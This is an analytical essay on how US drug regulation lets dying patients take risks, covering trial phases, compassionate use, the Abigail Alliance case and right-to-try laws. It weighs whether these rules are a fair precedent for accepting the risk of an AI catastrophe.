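# Letting dying patients take risks: drug regulation as a precedent for AI catastrophe risk

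## How drug approval limits risk, and why dying patients ask for exceptions

In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a public regulator has judged that it works and that its benefits outweigh its dangers. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and testing a drug to its standard takes years. People with fatal illnesses often cannot wait that long, so American law gives them several ways to take drugs that the agency would refuse to others.

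Some participants in the debate about artificial intelligence cite these exceptions as a precedent. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might bring cures and much longer lives, but it might also kill everyone. Some people would accept that risk for the benefits, and those who cite the precedent think AI policy should respect their willingness, much as drug policy seems to respect a dying patient's wish to try an unproven treatment. Whether the comparison holds depends on what drug regulators do and why.

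### The ordinary route to approval

A company that has tested a compound in the laboratory and in animals applies to the FDA for permission to give it to people. The agency has 30 days to object. It can put the study on hold if, for instance, the volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the company's materials would mislead them. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must also approve and monitor each study (Bodie, *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). A compound that is still being tested and that the FDA has not approved for sale is called an investigational drug.

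Trials in people then run in three phases. FDA's guide for the public, *Step 3*, gives the usual size and length of each phase and the rough share of drugs that move on from it.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit, and more side effects | About 33% |
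| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find rarer harms | About 25–30% |

At those rates, about 70 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 go on to phase 2, about 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass phase 3.

Trials get larger with each phase because small ones can miss deadly side effects. Suppose a drug kills one in every hundred people who take it. In a phase 1 trial of 80 people, there is a 45% chance that it kills nobody. In a phase 3 trial that gives the drug to 1,500 people, it would kill about 15.

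Even in the ordinary approval process, sick people take risks that healthy people do not. Researchers can often use healthy volunteers in phase 1, but they test cancer drugs on patients who have the cancer, because many of these drugs are so toxic that giving them to a healthy person would be hard to defend.

The FDA must find a drug safe and effective before approving it. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The regulations, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), call for trials that can separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. For decades the FDA read the law as requiring at least two such trials. The second trial guards against a fluke, because at the usual statistical threshold a useless drug passes about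 one trial in 40 by luck, but passes two independent trials only about one time in 1,600.

The FDA has long relaxed its two-study requirement for grave illnesses. According to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), the agency began accepting single studies more often for rare or fatal diseases in the 1990s, and over the last five years it approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on one study. Kaplan (2026) reviewed all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that a single trial would become the default for new drugs in general. In June the agency issued guidance along those lines, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness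 for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), but it is a draft for comment and has not yet taken effect.

The safety requirement is more flexible. Every drug can hurt somebody, so the FDA counts a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the people meant to take it. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) shows how much that judgement depends on the disease. The agency tolerates more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when safer treatments exist or when the drug is preventive and its users may be healthy. A pill that destroyed the liver of one patient in 200 might be safe, in this sense, as a treatment for an otherwise fatal cancer, but it would not be approved for hay fever.

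The FDA compares a drug's benefits and harms across the whole group of intended patients, and it acknowledges that some of them may see their own case differently. If nobody can tell in advance which patients would benefit, it will still refuse a drug that would do more harm than good across the group, even if some patients want it and would accept the danger.

### Three exceptions for the gravely ill

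The phases of human trials take roughly two to seven years in total before the FDA begins its final review, which is longer than someone with six months to live can wait. The main way to get an investigational drug early is to join a trial, but Bodie notes that some patients can't join because they are at the wrong stage of the disease, have a second illness, fall outside the age range or apply after the trial is full.

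The US therefore allows exceptions. Under compassionate use, which the FDA calls expanded access, the agency authorises treatment with an investigational drug outside a clinical trial. Right-to-try laws let patients take certain investigational drugs without asking the FDA. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early or indirect evidence. This evidence is often a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is used in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Later trials are supposed to confirm the benefit.

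### Why the dying can reasonably accept more risk

A patient can want one of these drugs without being reckless, mostly because of their baseline. The baseline is what a person can expect without taking the risky option, above all how much longer they would live.

Write L0 for the years a person can expect without the gamble and L1 for the years they can expect if it succeeds. Let p be the probability that it kills them at once. Someone who takes the gamble lives L1 years with probability 1 − p and no time at all otherwise, so their expected remaining life is (1 − p) × L1. That is longer than L0 whenever

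p < 1 − L0/L1.

The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of death at which taking the gamble still beats the baseline.

Suppose two people can take a drug that adds about five years of life if it works. One is dying and has half a year left, which the drug would extend to five years. Her threshold is 1 − 0.5/5, or 90%. The other is healthy and can expect 40 more years, which the drug would extend to 45. His threshold is 1 − 40/45, or about 11%. If the drug kills one person in five, taking it raises her expected remaining life from six months to four years but cuts his from 40 years to 36. By the same rule, she should take the drug and he should not.

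### A low baseline is not a taste for risk

Risk appetite is how large a chance of serious harm a person will accept for a given chance of benefit. By this measure, the dying woman has a much larger appetite than the healthy man. But as described, both choose whatever gives them the most expected years of life, and neither likes or dislikes risk itself. If another treatment cured her tomorrow, she would turn down the drug as he does, even though her attitude toward risk hadn't changed.

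People also differ in temperament, but with baselines this far apart, temperament has the smaller influence. Suppose the woman and the man are both cautious, in the sense that early years are worth more to them than later ones, so four years of life are worth only twice as much as one, and nine years only three times as much. The value of a life then grows with the square root of its length, and the threshold becomes 1 − √(L0/L1). Hers drops from 90% to 68%, and his from 11% to 6%. The cautious dying woman still accepts about six times the risk that the healthy man would accept if he were indifferent to risk.

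A doctor can establish from a scan and a blood test that a patient has little time left. A regulator can relax its rules for that reason alone, without knowing how willing the patient is to take risks or having a view on whether that willingness deserves respect.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only years of life. It leaves out pain, which could make the drug more attractive, because the illness may make the remaining months miserable, or less attractive, because the drug may leave survivors in a poor state. It also leaves out how the patient would use her last months. A patient who dies on the first day of treatment loses the time in which she would have said goodbye to her family. If she values each of those months at three times an ordinary month, her half year counts as a year and a half, and her threshold falls from 90% to 70%. The formula also assumes that patients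 must take the drug now or never, although some could wait for a better-tested one.

False hope distorts the result more than any of these. The formula assumes that everyone who survives the drug benefits from it. By the FDA's rough figures, only 8 to 10% of drugs that enter phase 2 pass phase 3. Companies drop some of them for commercial reasons, so this is not exactly the chance that a drug works. If we guess that the chance is one in ten, and that a drug that fails without killing the dying woman leaves her with her original half year, then she can expect 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 years if she survives the first dose. Her threshold is then 1 − 0.5/0.95, or about 47%, and the healthy man's falls to about 1%. A dying patient who feels sure that the drug will work may therefore accept nearly twice the risk that the odds justify.

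The patient is also unlikely to know precisely how likely the drug is to kill her. After phase 1, the evidence may come from a few dozen people, too few to show rare but deadly harms. This complicates any appeal to her wishes, because a regulator who turns her down may agree with her about what a few more years are worth and disagree only about her chance of getting them.

### The precedent argument

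The argument from drugs to AI can be set out in three premises:

1. Regulators let people with little to lose accept risks that they refuse to others.
2. They do so out of respect for those people's risk appetites.
3. The same respect is owed when society decides how much risk of AI catastrophe to run.

The drug cases test each premise, because they differ in who decides, who bears the risk and who can refuse.

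The easiest of these claims to support is that regulators are more lenient when people have little to lose. The FDA comes close to saying this in its own account of safety. How far the leniency goes, and whether it applies only to people who are gravely ill, are open questions.

The claim that regulators respect patients' risk appetites is much less secure. It has some support, since the FDA describes patients as experts in their own disease and gathers evidence on which trade-offs and uncertainties they find acceptable. But the agency treats that evidence as one input to its own judgement, and it can still refuse patients who are willing to take the risk. Bodie reports that for compassionate use, the law requires a doctor to determine that the probable risk from the drug is no greater than the probable risk from the disease. This test compares the drug with the patient's baseline, so a patient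 who enjoys danger gets no extra allowance. She must also give informed consent, which lets her refuse the drug but isn't enough to get her access to it. If regulators are mainly responding to low baselines, their practice gives little support for deferring to a healthy person's willingness to gamble.

An advocate of the AI gamble can reply that everyone's baseline is low, since everyone is going to die. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares 40 years of remaining life with a possible 1,400 and gets a threshold of 97% from the same formula. This reply would weaken the distinction between the dying and the healthy, and therefore much of the objection to the second premise.

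If a dying patient takes a drug and it kills her, people who declined the drug are unharmed. But many drugs also endanger people other than the patient, and regulators then have to consider third-party risk, which is risk that a choice places on people who did not make it. The FDA weighs the risk of transmission when it reviews drugs and vaccines for communicable diseases. For opioid painkillers, it considers the risk that people other than the patient will misuse the drug or be accidentally exposed to it. The kind of AI catastrophe at issue would affect everyone, including people who would have refused to take the risk.

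## Compassionate use and the lawsuit for a right to untested drugs

At first, drug companies and the FDA granted compassionate use at their discretion. For decades, a doctor who wanted an unapproved drug for a dying patient could ask them for it, and the FDA often agreed, but it had no detailed rules for such cases. This worked best for patients at large teaching hospitals, whose doctors knew they could ask. In the 1980s, AIDS led far more dying patients to seek unapproved drugs than this informal system could handle.

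### How AIDS turned favours into rules

In September 1986, researchers stopped a trial of AZT, the first drug to show real promise against AIDS. Nineteen of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The manufacturer soon began supplying AZT to patients outside the trial, and more than 4,000 people took it before the FDA approved it in March 1987.

Two months later, the FDA issued a regulation on what it called treatment use. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarised the terms twenty years later in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Patients outside a trial could get an investigational drug if they had a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The company also had to be testing the drug in a controlled trial and working towards approval. The FDA could still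 refuse if it saw no reasonable basis for thinking the drug worked, or if the drug would expose patients to an unreasonable and significant additional risk.

Activists thought this came too late in a drug's development to help most people with AIDS. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters organised by ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted earlier access to drugs and objected to trials that gave dying people placebos or excluded women and people who injected drugs.

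In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal institute for infectious diseases, endorsed a proposal that became known as the parallel track. People with AIDS who could not join a trial would get a promising drug while the trial continued. A company began supplying the drug ddI on this basis that autumn, and the government published its final policy in 1992. The policy required less evidence of effectiveness than the 1987 regulation, so patients could get a drug soon after phase 1.

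The activists had won earlier access for people outside the trials, but the trials still needed participants. The thousands of people who took AZT before its approval had good reason to want it only because 137 others had taken a placebo in a trial.

Congress wrote compassionate use into statute in 1997, and in 2009 the FDA replaced its older regulations with the current ones. These cover use by single patients, use by intermediate-sized groups, and widespread use of a drug close to approval. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) explains how the agency applies them.

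### From a doctor's request to the first dose

A patient cannot apply alone, so her doctor first asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, it normally signs a letter that lets the FDA consult the confidential file the agency already has on the drug, so the doctor doesn't have to supply manufacturing or animal toxicity data.

The doctor then sends the FDA a short form, which the agency estimates takes 45 minutes to complete. Bodie gives an estimate of eight hours for the older form. An institutional review board must also approve the treatment before it starts, though for a single patient the FDA lets the board's chair or another designated member approve it without a meeting. When the doctor files a new application, treatment may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, or earlier if the agency agrees. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that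 the median time for non-emergency requests was four days.

In an emergency, the doctor can telephone the FDA and start treatment as soon as an official agrees. The written application must follow within 15 working days, and the doctor must notify the review board within five working days of starting treatment.

The patient must also give informed consent. The consent form must make clear that the drug is investigational, for example by stating that the FDA has not found it safe or effective for her disease. If the patient is a child, the parents must give permission, and a child old enough to understand must also agree, which takes more than not objecting. When treatment ends, the FDA must receive a written summary of the results, including any harm to the patient.

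The patient can therefore always refuse, but her doctor, the company, the review board and the FDA can each refuse her too.

### What the FDA has to find

The central criteria are in section 312.305 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before authorising any compassionate use, the FDA must determine that:

1. the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, with no comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment;
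2. the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease;
3. access will not interfere with trials that could support the drug's approval, or otherwise compromise its development.

For single patients, the regulations also require the doctor to compare the drug's risk with the disease's risk, and the FDA to find that the patient cannot get the drug in a trial.

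Patients with a serious disease can qualify even if they are not dying. A disease counts as serious if it lasts or recurs and substantially affects day-to-day functioning, but a milder disease justifies less risk. The FDA may allow a drug for one patient and later refuse it for another with the same diagnosis, because the second has a different type of tumour or another illness that makes the drug more dangerous.

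The FDA may know things about the drug that neither the patient nor her doctor can find out, because companies send it results that they treat as trade secrets and the agency usually may not share them. A doctor who thinks the drug is worth trying can therefore receive a refusal without learning the evidence for it. The patient may find this hard to accept, but her willingness to take the drug may rest on a much poorer estimate of the danger than the agency's, and she might withdraw the request if she saw the file.

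The criterion on interference with trials protects other people. In many trials, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. A patient who could be sure of getting the drug from her own doctor would have little reason to join, and if enough patients stayed away, the trial would slow or fail.

Suppose a disease kills 2,000 people a year and a new drug would save one in five of them. The company gives it to 50 patients outside the trial and saves ten of them. If this delays the trial, and therefore approval, by a month, about 33 people die whom the drug would have saved. Doubts about whether the drug works don't change the comparison, because if it doesn't work, neither early access nor faster approval would save anyone.

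For this reason, the FDA generally wants patients who get a drug outside a trial to be ineligible for the trials or unable to reach them. Treating these patients doesn't reduce trial enrolment, though it uses some of the company's time and drug supply. The agency worries most about large access programmes and about rare diseases, where even a series of single requests could leave a trial with too few patients. It may stop authorising requests for a drug if it finds that access is delaying the drug's development.

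Future patients thus bear a third-party risk that does not come from infection or misuse. Even if a dying woman's use of an investigational drug would physically harm nobody else, the FDA can refuse her access in order to protect those patients.

### Nearly every request succeeds

The FDA rarely refuses requests for compassionate use. Its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* shows how many new single-patient applications the agency received for drugs and biological products, and how many it allowed to proceed.

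| Fiscal year | Requests | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 | 98.1% |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 | 99.6% |
| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 | 99.4% |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 | 98.2% |
| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 | 98.8% |
| Total | 17,964 | 17,806 | 99.1% |

More than half of the requests came in 2020, the first year of Covid-19. That year the FDA's centre for biological products received 6,292 emergency applications, most of them probably for blood plasma from people who had recovered from the virus. Excluding 2020, the agency allowed 98.7% of requests. Over the five years, it turned down about one in 53 non-emergency requests and one in 293 emergency requests.

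These were still the latest agency-wide totals when FactCheck.org published *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). Newer figures are partial. The FDA's cancer centre processed 761 single-patient applications in 2024, according to the agency's *OCE Professional Education and Resources 2024*. In August 2026, *Expanded Access* (2026), from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, again put the usual approval rate at about 99%.

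The FDA does not let dying patients take whatever they like. Almost no requests reach the agency before a doctor has judged the treatment worthwhile and a company has agreed to supply it, so most of the bad ideas have already been dropped. The FDA can also ask for changes to a treatment plan before allowing it, and these requests still count as allowed.

The agency does refuse requests when it has concerns about the drug itself. In fiscal year 2018 its centre for biological products allowed only 52 of 123 non-emergency requests. Many of the 123 were for a single product that each patient's doctor was willing to give, but the FDA explained that it had found the risks unreasonable for those patients or had too little information to judge.

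### Why companies refuse more often

The FDA cannot order a company to supply a drug. Lurie, who has since left the agency, told FactCheck.org that "companies are more likely to say no than the FDA, by far." Other specialists agree, but nobody knows how often companies refuse. They have to publish their policies on compassionate use, but not how many requests they receive or turn down.

A 2019 survey of 29 manufacturers by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a partial picture. Bodie reports that 19 of them said on their websites that they would consider individual requests, and four said they would not. A company that considers requests may still turn most of them down.

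Companies often don't have enough of an experimental drug to provide it for compassionate use. For an early trial, a company may make only enough for the participants, and it doesn't want to build a larger plant before knowing whether the drug works. Compassionate use also takes up staff who would otherwise be running trials, and it brings in no profit because the FDA lets companies charge only their direct costs.

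Some companies fear lawsuits. Others worry that a very sick patient will die soon after taking the drug and that the death will count against the drug. The FDA has tried to calm this second fear by saying that it knows of no case in which reports of harm from compassionate use prevented an approval, and that it does not intend to reject a drug solely because of such a report. According to Bodie, some manufacturers remain unconvinced.

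In 2014, Chimerix refused to give an experimental antiviral drug to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old boy who had a severe infection after a bone marrow transplant. Its chief executive argued that the company had to supply the drug fairly or not at all, and that it must not delay an approval that would help hundreds or thousands of others. After a public campaign, the company changed course and the boy got the drug. The company's reasons for refusing were partly commercial, but its chief executive also had a point about fairness. A patient whose family can attract national attention may not have the strongest medical case, and a company that gives in to publicity may help one child at the expense of others whose cases are unknown to the public.

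A patient who wants untested drugs therefore faces two obstacles, and a legal right against the government removes only one of them, which mattered for the people who went to court.

### Does "safe" mean anything to the dying?

Patients had first tried to win access by arguing about what the drug statute means. In the 1970s, thousands of Americans with cancer wanted laetrile, which was made from apricot kernels and which the FDA had never approved. A group of patients sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that the words "safe" and "effective" could not sensibly apply to people who would die of cancer whatever they took.

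In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Congress had made no exception for the terminally ill, and the justices thought the law's safety and effectiveness requirements could sensibly apply to them. A drug can help a dying person by prolonging her life or easing her pain, and it is unsafe for her if the possible benefit does not offset the risk of death or injury. The Court also noted that doctors cannot always tell who is terminally ill, so patients with a treatable cancer might take a useless drug until it was too late to treat them. An exemption for the dying would also have opened a market to sellers of fake cancer cures, and the Court listed many of them.

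The acceptable-risk threshold leads to the same conclusion. A drug that does nothing cannot lengthen anyone's life, so the acceptable risk of taking it is zero, even for a woman with a week to live. Her low baseline makes a large risk reasonable only when the drug offers some chance of a longer or better life. In 1982, doctors reported the results of giving laetrile to 178 cancer patients. It did not cure them, slow their cancers or lengthen their lives, and some had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood.

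Under the ruling, the FDA could still accept more risk when a disease was more severe. The Court rejected only the claim that dying patients have nothing left for a regulator to protect. Because the Court had decided what the statute meant, patients who wanted to bypass the FDA would need a constitutional argument.

### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs was a university student with head and neck cancer. Her oncologist thought one of two investigational drugs might help, but she could not get into a suitable trial, and the companies did not supply the drugs outside one. She died in June 2001, aged 21. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters.

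In 2003, the Alliance petitioned the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to terminally ill patients after phase 1. It accepted that extensive testing made sense for people with other treatments available, but argued that those without any could die waiting. The FDA had already responded to an earlier version of the proposal. It conceded that the proposal raised important questions but doubted that it would help patients. The Alliance and the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, then sued.

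They claimed a right under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. American courts read this as protecting certain fundamental rights against almost any interference. The Alliance asked the court to recognise such a right for terminally ill adults with no approved options left, so that they could obtain drugs that had completed phase 1.

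The district court dismissed the case, but on May 2, 2006 a panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Judith Rogers wrote for the majority that such patients had a fundamental right to seek potentially life-saving drugs. The ruling sent the case back to the district court without releasing any drugs. There, the FDA would have had to show that its policy served a compelling interest and restricted patients no more than necessary.

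The government asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, and they agreed in November. On August 7, 2007, they ruled 8–2 against the Alliance. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote the majority opinion.

The D.C. Circuit applied a test that the Supreme Court had used ten years earlier to reject a right to assisted suicide. Under that test, a court may recognise a new fundamental right only if the right is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The Alliance pointed out that the FDA had not required proof of effectiveness before 1962. Griffith replied that governments had regulated the safety of drugs for much longer, and that phase 1 does not settle whether a drug is safe.

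The Alliance and its allies tended to overstate what phase 1 can show. The Washington Legal Foundation's announcement of the ruling described the drugs as already proven safe. But the court noted that phase 1 mainly shows whether a drug is safe enough for further human testing, and phase 1 trials are so small that they can miss deadly side effects.

Because the majority found no fundamental right, the FDA needed only a rational reason for its policy, and protecting patients from drugs with unknown effects met that standard. The majority left it to Congress and the agency to weigh the risks and benefits of earlier access. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2008.

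Rogers dissented, joined by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg. The majority had looked for a long tradition of access to experimental drugs, which nobody would expect to find because the modern system for testing them is only decades old. She thought it should have considered the older and deeper right to try to save one's own life, which the common law had long protected through self-defence and related doctrines. In her view, the government could still limit that right but would have to justify doing so.

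Much depends on how broadly a court describes the right. Hardly any claim about a new technology can succeed under the majority's narrow description, while under Rogers's broad one judges would have to apply their strictest test to much of drug law, including rules they know much less about than the FDA does. Even people who sympathised with the patients saw this difficulty. *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the ruling legally correct but favoured a policy that would let the terminally ill take whatever experimental drugs they could get.

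The right that her father's group claimed might not have helped Abigail Burroughs, because she would still have needed a company willing to supply the drug. The Alliance could answer that companies would be more willing to sell drugs at a profit than to provide them at cost. This is probably true, but it is also the most worrying part of the proposal, because a company that could sell a drug after phase 1 would have less reason to pay for the trials that show whether it works. If the drug had many possible uses, the prospect of selling it to other patients would still be a strong incentive to run those trials. That incentive would be much weaker for a drug that treats only a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it, since most of the market would be terminally ill patients who could already buy it.

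### Medical self-defence

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who founded the blog, had made the fullest case for the patients a few months before the final ruling, in *Medical Self-Defense, Prohibited Experimental Therapies, and Payment for Organs* (2007). He starts from the right of self-defence. A woman may kill an attacker if that is the only way to save her life. Under the abortion law of the time, she could also end a pregnancy that threatened her life, even at a late stage. Volokh argues that if she may protect herself by such drastic means, the government should need a very good reason to stop her from protecting herself with a drug, which injures nobody else.

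Griffith answered that self-defence covers reasonable force, and that a patient who takes an unproven and possibly dangerous drug is not using reasonable force. He saw the case as being about a right to take enormous risks for a chance of being saved.

This reply to Volokh is incomplete, because the law does not require people to prove that their self-defence will work. A woman with only a kitchen knife may use it against a gunman, although she will probably lose and may die sooner for trying. Poor odds alone therefore cannot rule out the drug either.

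But the woman with the knife can see the threat and her weapon. The patient has to rely on other people to tell her what the drug will do, and under the Alliance's proposal one of them would be the company selling it. The FDA often knows more about the drug than her doctor does. Stopping her from taking it is therefore less like holding back a woman's arm during an attack than Volokh suggests. This doesn't prove that the agency should have the final say, since it could publish what it knows and leave the choice to the patient.

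The comparison with self-defence also leaves out the people who need the trials. Self-defence has limits that protect bystanders, so someone who shoots wildly into a crowd while fighting off a robber may be liable for the people he hits. One patient who takes a drug outside a trial will rarely affect anyone else, but if thousands buy it, the trial may never finish, and later patients will have to take the same risk with no better evidence. A defender of Volokh's view can accept restrictions when trials are at risk and still object to refusing patients who could not have joined one. The compassionate-use rules already treat those patients more generously. The remaining disagreement is about who should decide that the drug is too dangerous for them.

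Even if Volokh and the dissenters had won, willingness to take risks would not by itself have given anyone a right to a drug. Self-defence requires a threat to life, and the Alliance claimed the right only for terminally ill people with no approved treatment left. A healthy man eager to try the same drug would have had no claim, even if he sincerely accepted the danger. Under current law, even dying patients have no such right. Others must review their request, and the FDA nearly always grants permission but can refuse a patient who fully accepts the risk. The court left Congress free to change that, and in 2018 Congress passed a law that lets some patients bypass the agency.

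## Right-to-try laws, from dying patients to anyone who consents

The campaign for that law began in the states. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market policy group in Arizona, drafted a model bill that would let dying patients get investigational drugs directly from the manufacturer, and urged state legislators to pass it. Colorado enacted a version in May 2014. Later that year, Arizona's voters approved another with nearly 80% of the vote, according to *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026). Bodie counts 33 states with such laws by January 2017 and 40 by spring 2018.

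The state laws could do little by themselves, because federal law still required the FDA's permission and states probably had no power to waive it. But the institute was campaigning for a principle as well as for access to drugs. It believed that nobody should need the federal government's permission to try to save her own life. The Abigail Alliance had made much the same argument in court and lost, but legislators were more receptive.

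Senator Ron Johnson introduced a federal right-to-try bill in January 2017. The Senate passed an amended version that August without a recorded objection, the House passed it 250 to 169 in May 2018, and President Trump signed it on May 30. The law's full title includes the names of four people with ALS or Duchenne muscular dystrophy, two muscle-wasting diseases that no drug could cure.

### What the 2018 act allows

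To qualify under the Right to Try Act, a patient must have a life-threatening disease. A doctor must certify that she has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug she wants. She must also give written informed consent.

"Life-threatening" covers more people than "dying". Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA while Congress debated the bill, wanted to limit it to terminal illness, because doctors can manage many life-threatening diseases for years. Bodie gives diabetes and heart disease as examples, and warns that people with chronic conditions might take extreme risks when existing treatments would give them a normal lifespan. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because a patient who is doing well on an approved drug has not exhausted her options. It is greater for a patient who has exhausted them but could live with the disease for another 20 years.

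The drug must meet four conditions:

1. it has completed a phase 1 trial;
2. the FDA has not approved it for any use;
3. the company has applied for approval, or is testing the drug in a trial meant to show that it works;
4. the company has not stopped developing or producing it, and the FDA has not placed it on clinical hold.

The FDA therefore keeps some control. If it halts the testing of a drug because the risks look unreasonable, nobody can get the drug under the act either. But the agency no longer decides whether the possible benefit to each patient justifies the risk to her. The act also removes the institutional review board and exempts these treatments from the federal rules on protecting human subjects, which set out what a patient must learn before she consents. The act requires consent without defining it, although the House had earlier passed a more specific bill.

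Several clauses address companies' reasons for refusing to supply drugs. The FDA may not use right-to-try patients' outcomes to delay or reject a drug unless it finds them critical to judging the drug's safety or the company asks it to consider them. A patient injured by the drug generally cannot sue the manufacturer, and she can sue her doctor only for serious wrongdoing, such as gross negligence or reckless misconduct. Nobody can sue a company for refusing to supply a drug.

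Congress set up funds to compensate people injured by childhood and smallpox vaccines when it protected the makers from lawsuits, but it created no such fund for right-to-try patients. Insurers do not have to pay for the drug, or for hospital care if the drug makes the patient worse, so she may have to pay for both. The company may charge her no more than its direct costs, as in compassionate use.

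Under right-to-try laws, companies must report to the FDA once a year on how many doses they supplied, how many patients they treated and what serious harms they know of. In a trial or under compassionate use, they would have to report a serious and unexpected harm immediately. If two patients died a month apart, the FDA might therefore learn of the problem many months later under right-to-try than it would under the other systems.

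The act does not require any company to supply a drug. It closes with a statement from the Senate that the law "will not, and cannot, create a cure or effective therapy where none exists".

### Twenty-one drugs and an unknown number of patients

Companies had no deadline for their annual reports until November 2022, when an FDA rule took effect. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. These were still the latest figures in June 2026. The total is 21, but the number of different drugs may be lower, because a drug supplied in two periods would presumably count twice.

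The public does not know how many patients have taken drugs under the right-to-try law. Companies have to report the number of patients to the FDA, but the agency only has to publish the number of drugs, and it did not answer when FactCheck.org asked for the number of patients. President Trump has often claimed that the law saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* reports that the White House gave no evidence for this, and that the Goldwater Institute could not say how many people had used the law. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that there had been "a handful of reported cases".

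The FDA allowed about 17,800 single-patient requests for compassionate use in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. This figure counts patients' requests rather than drugs, and one company could in principle have treated hundreds of people with a single right-to-try drug. But in a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had attempted compassionate use and 14% had attempted right to try, which also suggests that right to try is the less common route.

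### Is the FDA the obstacle?

The law's critics had predicted this result. Patricia Zettler, a law professor who has worked on drug regulation in government, points out that the FDA was already allowing about 99% of requests, so removing the need for its permission could not change much. The act has since been a rough test of her argument, because if thousands of patients had been waiting only for the FDA's permission, many of them should have got drugs once the act removed that requirement.

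Alison Bateman-House, who studies compassionate use at New York University, explains that large companies avoid right-to-try because they will need the FDA's approval to sell a drug and gain nothing by bypassing the agency beforehand. The FDA's changes to treatment plans can also help the drug's development while protecting the patient. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have both said they want the FDA involved.

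Jeffrey Singer, a doctor and senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the act and now says it failed. In a May 2026 Reason article, *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, he recalls that a man with ALS whose name is in the act's title still could not get treatment in 2019 because companies declined to provide it. Singer accepts that much of the refusal comes from companies, doctors and hospitals, and he would not force them to take part. But he blames the FDA for some of their caution, because companies fear that a patient's death could hurt their chances of winning its final approval.

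If Singer is right, the 99% figure is weaker evidence than the critics think, because it leaves out patients whose requests companies refused for fear of the FDA. Bateman-House's explanation partly supports him, since she too thinks companies behave as they do because they will need the agency's approval later. But Congress wrote the clause on outcome data to calm this fear, and companies still did not take part. According to the FDA's table, the agency has never used results from right-to-try patients to judge a drug's safety. Companies may not trust the clause, because its exception for critical safety information could cover the deaths that worry them. They also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with the FDA, such as a shortage of the drug or of staff.

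Singer and Bateman-House agree that the campaign's publicity did some good. Patients and doctors learned that they could ask for unapproved drugs, and some patients then got them through compassionate use. Singer also credits the campaign with getting the FDA to simplify its application. The timing fits, since the agency proposed its 45-minute form in February 2015, less than a year after Colorado passed its law, but the FDA may have had other reasons.

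### Regulators' tolerance and patients' willingness

Singer's broader complaint would stand even if the FDA refused almost nobody. He thinks the system is based on the risks regulators will tolerate on patients' behalf, when it should be based on the risks patients will accept. He is thinking of people with advanced melanoma, some of whom wanted RP1, an experimental treatment that the FDA had just declined to approve. He argues that delay is often the worst possible outcome for them.

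He would replace the FDA's veto with independent certification. Public or private organisations would assess experimental drugs and publish their conclusions, which might conflict. Patients and their doctors would read them and decide whether to use a drug, and no certifier could keep it from a patient who still wanted it.

The American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, opposes right-to-try laws because it thinks they weaken protections for patients without improving access. Four former FDA commissioners also warned Congress that the federal bill would erode protections for vulnerable people. Singer concedes that lower standards could let in useless or dangerous treatments, but replies that the present system denies people treatment, which can also harm them.

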